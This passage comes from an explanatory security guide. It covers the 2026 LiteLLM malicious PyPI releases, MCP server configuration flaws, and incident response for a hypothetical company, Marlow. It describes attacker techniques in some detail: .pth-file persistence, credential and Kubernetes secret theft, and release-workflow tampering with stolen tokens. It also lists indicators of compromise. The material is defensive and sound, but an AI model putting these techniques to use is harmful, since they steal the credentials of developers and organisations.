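| LiteLLM's form runs any command | LiteLLM's maintainers | Operators limit who can add servers, then update | CVE-2026-30623 |
| LangFlow's form runs any command | LangFlow's maintainers | Operators take LangFlow off the public internet | No CVE number in OX's advisory |
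| The TypeScript kit accepts other services' tokens | The kit's maintainers, with each server's developer | Developers update and change the setting | CVE-2026-111771, plus one for each affected product that others install |
| A new settings page at Marlow lets staff paste in a server's command | Marlow's developers | Marlow's developers remove the page | An internal ticket |

In the last case, nobody outside Marlow can help. The company doesn't distribute its assistant, so the flaw wouldn't normally get a CVE record. Updating the kit wouldn't make the page safer either. Marlow's developers would have to recognise from their own code that the form for adding servers can also be used to run programs.

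## Responding when a component has been compromised

Operators can usually fix an ordinary flaw by installing the corrected version, but updating isn't enough after a malicious release because the malware may already have copied every password on the machine. Attackers published such releases of the gateway library LiteLLM on PyPI in March and October 2026.

### How the March attacker could publish LiteLLM

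A group called TeamPCP published the March releases. Five days earlier it had released a poisoned version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the written account by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three weaknesses in that system:

- It installed Trivy without fixing a version.
- All build steps shared one environment, so each could read the others' secrets.
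- The passwords for publishing releases were stored there and stayed valid for a long time.

With a stolen password, the attacker could upload packages straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public code.

The Trivy explanation is likely but unproven. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, checked logs from the build step that installed Trivy and found the clean version, 0.69.3, in every sampled run from 19 to 24 March. Proulx thought it more likely that a developer or another build job had run the poisoned copy from GitHub or Docker. A few days later, Dholakia and Jaff, with help from Google's security company Mandiant, still called the Trivy route their current understanding.

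The attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only when a program loaded its proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files whenever it starts, so the malware ran even when someone ran an unrelated Python program.

Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), version 1.82.8 encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain not connected to LiteLLM. If the malware found a suitable access token for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, it also read all the secrets in the cluster and tried to install a backdoor on each of its machines.

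### The morning of 24 March

FutureSearch, which makes an AI research product, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces its engineer's investigation almost minute by minute. Combined with the other accounts, it gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.8 |
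| 10:58 | The engineer's code editor starts an MCP server and downloads 1.82.8 with it |
| 11:09 | The laptop freezes and the engineer forces it to shut down |
| 11:40 | The engineer finds the malicious file |
| 11:48 | Another user posts a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page |
| 11:58 | The engineer downloads a fresh copy from PyPI, confirms the malware and emails PyPI |
| 12:49 | The attacker closes the public warning from the chief executive's GitHub account |
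| About 13:11 | PyPI blocks further downloads |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted both versions |

FutureSearch had pinned its own project to an older, safe version of LiteLLM. The malicious version arrived because the editor used `uvx` to launch an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM. Marlow Freight originally used the same launcher for the volunteer's database server.

The engineer noticed only because the malware had a bug. Each copy started another Python process, which started the malware again, until the laptop was running about 11,000 processes. The coding assistant Claude Code at first classified these processes as harmless and identified the malware only after the engineer had asked it several times to keep looking.

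Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The table's 13:11 is based on PyPI's figure, which is more credible because the engineer could still download the malware at 11:58, well after both shorter windows had ended.

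FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period, though neither figure measures the number of victims. If both counts are right, about 60% of the downloads came after the shorter window, so anyone who checks old logs for only those 46 minutes could miss them.

### The October compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its publishing passwords, separated its build steps and adopted trusted publishing. FutureSearch had written that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. This is plausible because the attacker bypassed the official build, but in October an attacker used the official build.

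*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when somebody published a configuration file containing the administrator's key for an internal tool. About three hours later a colleague deleted the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens and to change the release workflow so that it could build from a lookalike copy of the code. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so the attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang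 acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC and stayed there until 13:23. The official Docker images were also malicious, and LiteLLM did not remove them until 14:20 because it had to wake the people with access. In March, the official Docker image had been safe because it pinned its dependencies. A company that trusted the image because of March could have been infected in October if it used the `latest` tag. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the official pipeline had also signed the release, so checking the signature would not have helped.

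The October malware also took passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and AI provider keys stored in the LiteLLM proxy's database.

### Who was harmed

The clearest known victim of the March attack is Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, but Mercor did not answer questions about the claim.

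Larger estimates are less certain. In August, the security company CloudSEK linked a collection of stolen files to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) notes that this figure counts potentially exposed organisations, not victims. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) misreported the collection's roughly 434,000 files as "over 430,000 CI/CD pipelines".

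Much of that exposure may not have come through LiteLLM. CPO Magazine quotes the security company SOCRadar, which found that the records began at 18:05 UTC on 19 March. That is 22 minutes after TeamPCP released the poisoned version of Trivy and more than four days before the first malicious version of LiteLLM. A company that never used LiteLLM could therefore be in the collection because it ran Trivy.

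*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads for October. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. When an attacker runs models on a stolen account, the account's owner is billed for the usage.

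### Finding out whether the bad version was ever installed

Suppose Marlow's gateway library is LiteLLM and a developer reads about the March attack that afternoon. The developer first needs to know whether any company machine installed version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, even briefly.

The command `pip show litellm` displays only the version currently installed in one environment. If an automatic update had since replaced 1.82.8, the command would show a safe version even though the stolen passwords still worked. The developer also has to search installation logs, build logs, container images and the caches of pip and uv. LiteLLM may also have been installed as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

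Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how the company, which makes tools for AI developers, began by auditing the build pipelines of all its repositories. This is a sensible place to start because pipelines constantly install packages and often hold a company's most powerful credentials.

LiteLLM published two user-written scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the bad versions, but they can miss infections. By default they search only up to 12:44 UTC, although LiteLLM warned about installations up to 16:00. Their search pattern matches pip's `litellm-1.82.8` but not uv's `litellm==1.82.8`, and FutureSearch counted 8,901 downloads of that version by uv. Anyone who relied on a clean result should extend the time window, add uv's format to the pattern, and run the scripts again.

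### Isolating the machine and replacing credentials

If a machine did run the malware, Marlow should first disconnect it from the network, which stops the theft and keeps the evidence. Switching the machine off could destroy some of that evidence. FutureSearch's forced shutdown interrupted the malware while it was installing its backdoor, leaving an empty file, but also destroyed diagnostic information that would have helped the investigation.

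Marlow must also stop whatever installed the malware. After FutureSearch's engineer cleaned the laptop, opening the code editor triggered the malicious package again. Restarting the assistant could do the same on a server that still used `uvx` for the database entry, so the developers should remove that entry from the configuration before restarting it.

Next, someone has to replace every credential the machine could reach, working from a different, clean machine so that the malware can't steal the new ones. For Marlow's host, these are the AI provider's key, the database password, the tokens for the ticketing and email servers, and any SSH or cloud keys on the same server. The credentials a thief could use most easily should come first. Those are the cloud and AI provider keys, which work from anywhere on the internet. The database password can wait an hour because it works only inside Marlow's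 network.

Creating a new key isn't enough if the old one still works. LiteLLM's forgotten key was still valid more than four months after somebody deleted the file containing it. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of*, some credentials from the March campaign still worked nearly five months later. Marlow should revoke each old credential, then try logging in with it to confirm it no longer works.

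### Rebuilding and searching for what remains

Deleting the malicious file may not be enough, because the malware may have installed something else. It is safer to rebuild the machine from a clean system image and a lock file from before the attack. Marlow should also empty the package caches, which may still hold the bad version. LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with its source code and published their hashes, so Marlow's developers could check the version they return to against that list.

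Before wiping the disk, they should copy it and look for known traces:

| Attack | Trace |
|---|---|
| March | `litellm_init.pth` in Python's package folder |
| March | `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py`, or a service called `sysmon` |
| March | Kubernetes pods with names beginning `node-setup-` |
| March | Connections to `models.litellm.cloud` or `checkmarx.zone` |
| October | `cook.pth` in Python's package folder |

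Finding none of these is weak evidence that a machine is clean, since an attacker can easily change a filename. Rebuilding the machine also doesn't remove access the attacker has gained elsewhere. In October, the attacker used LiteLLM's GitHub owner token to run workflows that extracted more tokens, so revoking the first token then would have left the attacker with the others. Marlow would therefore need to check every service that accepted a stolen credential for new accounts, new keys, changed code and, in the mailboxes, new forwarding rules. The check should cover the period from the infection until Marlow revoked the credential.

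### Telling the people affected

Marlow should tell its AI provider and the companies behind its ticketing and email servers that somebody may have its tokens, because their logs may show misuse that Marlow can't see. If the attacker could have read the customer records, customers need to know too. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

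The first notice will probably contain mistakes. Jensen and Wang admit that some of LiteLLM's status updates during the October investigation were inaccurate or incomplete. A company in Marlow's position should still notify customers early so they can protect themselves, say which facts it has confirmed, and correct the rest later.

### What the earlier precautions save at Marlow

How much of this work Marlow has to do depends on where LiteLLM arrives and what the developers did beforehand:

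| How version 1.82.8 could arrive | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| A rebuild of the host picks the newest gateway library | The malware reads the AI provider's key, the database password and both servers' tokens | The lock file selects an older version, so there is nothing to replace |
| `uvx` fetches it as a dependency of the database server | The malware runs with the host's permissions and can read the same credentials | Marlow starts a fixed program, so nothing new arrives |

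The bill of materials saves time in both cases if it lists dependencies at every depth and Marlow keeps old copies. The developers can use it to answer the first question in minutes. A three-day waiting period, which PyPI suggests as an example, would have avoided both the March and October releases even if somebody had updated the lock file on the wrong day.

If the malware got into the database server's container, it would find one password and have no route to the attacker's domain. But somebody has to build that container's image on a machine with internet access, and the malware can run during the build, so the build machine shouldn't hold any credentials it doesn't need.

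The host is the weak point in Marlow's design. It runs the gateway library and holds the credentials for every server, so running the servers in containers doesn't help if the gateway is malicious. Marlow could fix this by running the gateway as a separate program in its own container, with only the AI provider's key and a connection only to the provider. An attacker could then steal that key only by sending it through the provider. The change would take some work, but LiteLLM's two compromises in seven months are a good reason to make it.

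Replacing publishing credentials is more urgent when the malware is a worm, meaning that it spreads by itself. In June 2026, a worm variant hit MCP-themed Python packages and looked for the keys of AI coding assistants. PyPI describes the general cycle, in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers, attackers use the tokens to infect more packages, and those packages infect more developers. A developer who publishes packages should therefore revoke those tokens first, because a delay also puts other people's machines at risk.

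### How news of a malicious release reaches operators

PyPI's quarantine stopped new downloads, but it could not alert people who had already installed LiteLLM. The project's GitHub page, the obvious place for them to check, was unreliable. The attacker had closed the warning posted there, and Proulx found that 293 of its 334 comments were automated filler such as "Thanks, that helped!" Somebody who looked at 13:00 might have concluded that the problem was solved. During an incident, an operator should check the registry and a vulnerability database as well as the project's own page.

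A formal advisory takes longer but reaches more people. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) publishes PyPI's advisory in a form that scanners such as pip-audit can read, and GitHub published its own advisory under another number. Schaumann (2026) sent both to a public security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, about 28 hours after the first upload, by which time the thieves could already have used what they had stolen.

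LiteLLM now plans to give some operators earlier notice of ordinary flaws. For the most severe flaws, it will first distribute fixes through a private registry and publish the patch and advisory later. Organisations with access to the registry will have time to update before the details are public, but others will stay exposed and uninformed for longer. Anyone who gets the private fix can also compare it with the old version to work out the flaw.

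### Malicious packages without a CVE record

Many malicious packages never get a CVE record, because the CVE catalogue lists flaws in products, and a package written to steal email has no flaw to correct. When an attacker tampers with a legitimate product, the compromise sometimes gets a CVE record. The backdoor planted in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, is listed as CVE-2024-3094. The OSV database lists the email-stealing server postmark-mcp under a malicious-package number, MAL-2025-47604. A company that follows only CVE records will miss many of these cases, so Marlow's nightly check should also use a source that covers malicious packages.

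Like `pip show`, a scanner that checks only current versions can give false reassurance after an update. To find malicious releases, it also needs to search the company's past component lists.

### Exploitability statements

In a VEX statement, a supplier gives one of four answers about a known problem in its product: not affected, affected, fixed, or under investigation. A supplier that answers "not affected" should give a reason, and one that answers "affected" should say what customers can do. If the volunteer's database server included a clean version of LiteLLM, a simplified statement might read:

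```yaml
problem: PYSEC-2026-2
product: shipments-db-server 1.4.2
status: not_affected
reason: vulnerable_code_not_present
detail: the package includes litellm 1.82.6
```

Marlow's scanner could read this and suppress the alert. But the statement would be reliable only if the package fixed the exact versions of its dependencies. If the volunteer let `uvx` choose the version of LiteLLM, nobody could tell from the package alone which version Marlow's server installed on 24 March.

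Another standard reason for declaring a product unaffected is that it never runs the vulnerable code. This is often valid for ordinary flaws, but it would have been wrong for LiteLLM 1.82.8, whose malware ran whenever Python started. Marlow should therefore ignore that reason in statements about malicious releases unless the supplier explains why the malware could not have started.

### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

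The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires some suppliers to report these events. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 apply from 11 September 2026 (Article 71). Those duties also cover products that were already on the EU market.

The duties bind manufacturers of products with digital elements, which includes companies that supply software commercially under their own name, even free of charge. A manufacturer must report two kinds of event through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

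| Deadline | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Severe incident affecting the product's security |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

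An incident counts as severe if, for example, it has put, or could put, malicious code into users' systems. The October LiteLLM release meets that test and came about six weeks after the rules began to apply. The company behind LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October. If the company counts as a manufacturer on the EU market, which seems likely because it sells an enterprise edition, its early warning was due at about the same time the next day and its fuller notification on 24 October. The March releases came before the rules applied.

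Reports go to the authorities rather than into a public catalogue, so they don't directly warn operators. Article 14 separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the harm.

Open-source maintainers have lighter duties. Someone who contributes to a project they aren't responsible for, or publishes software without any commercial activity, has no reporting duty under the Act. Open-source software stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use. They must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they help develop the product, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development. Stewards can't be fined for breaking the Act. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report.

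Marlow built its assistant for its own staff and doesn't sell it, so it isn't a manufacturer of that software. The volunteer who wrote the database server probably isn't one either, and has no duty under the Act to warn Marlow. The start-up's email server is harder to classify, because the Act covers a remote service only when it forms part of a product and the product needs it to work. Either way, Marlow can use its contract to require the start-up to report any compromise within 24 hours.
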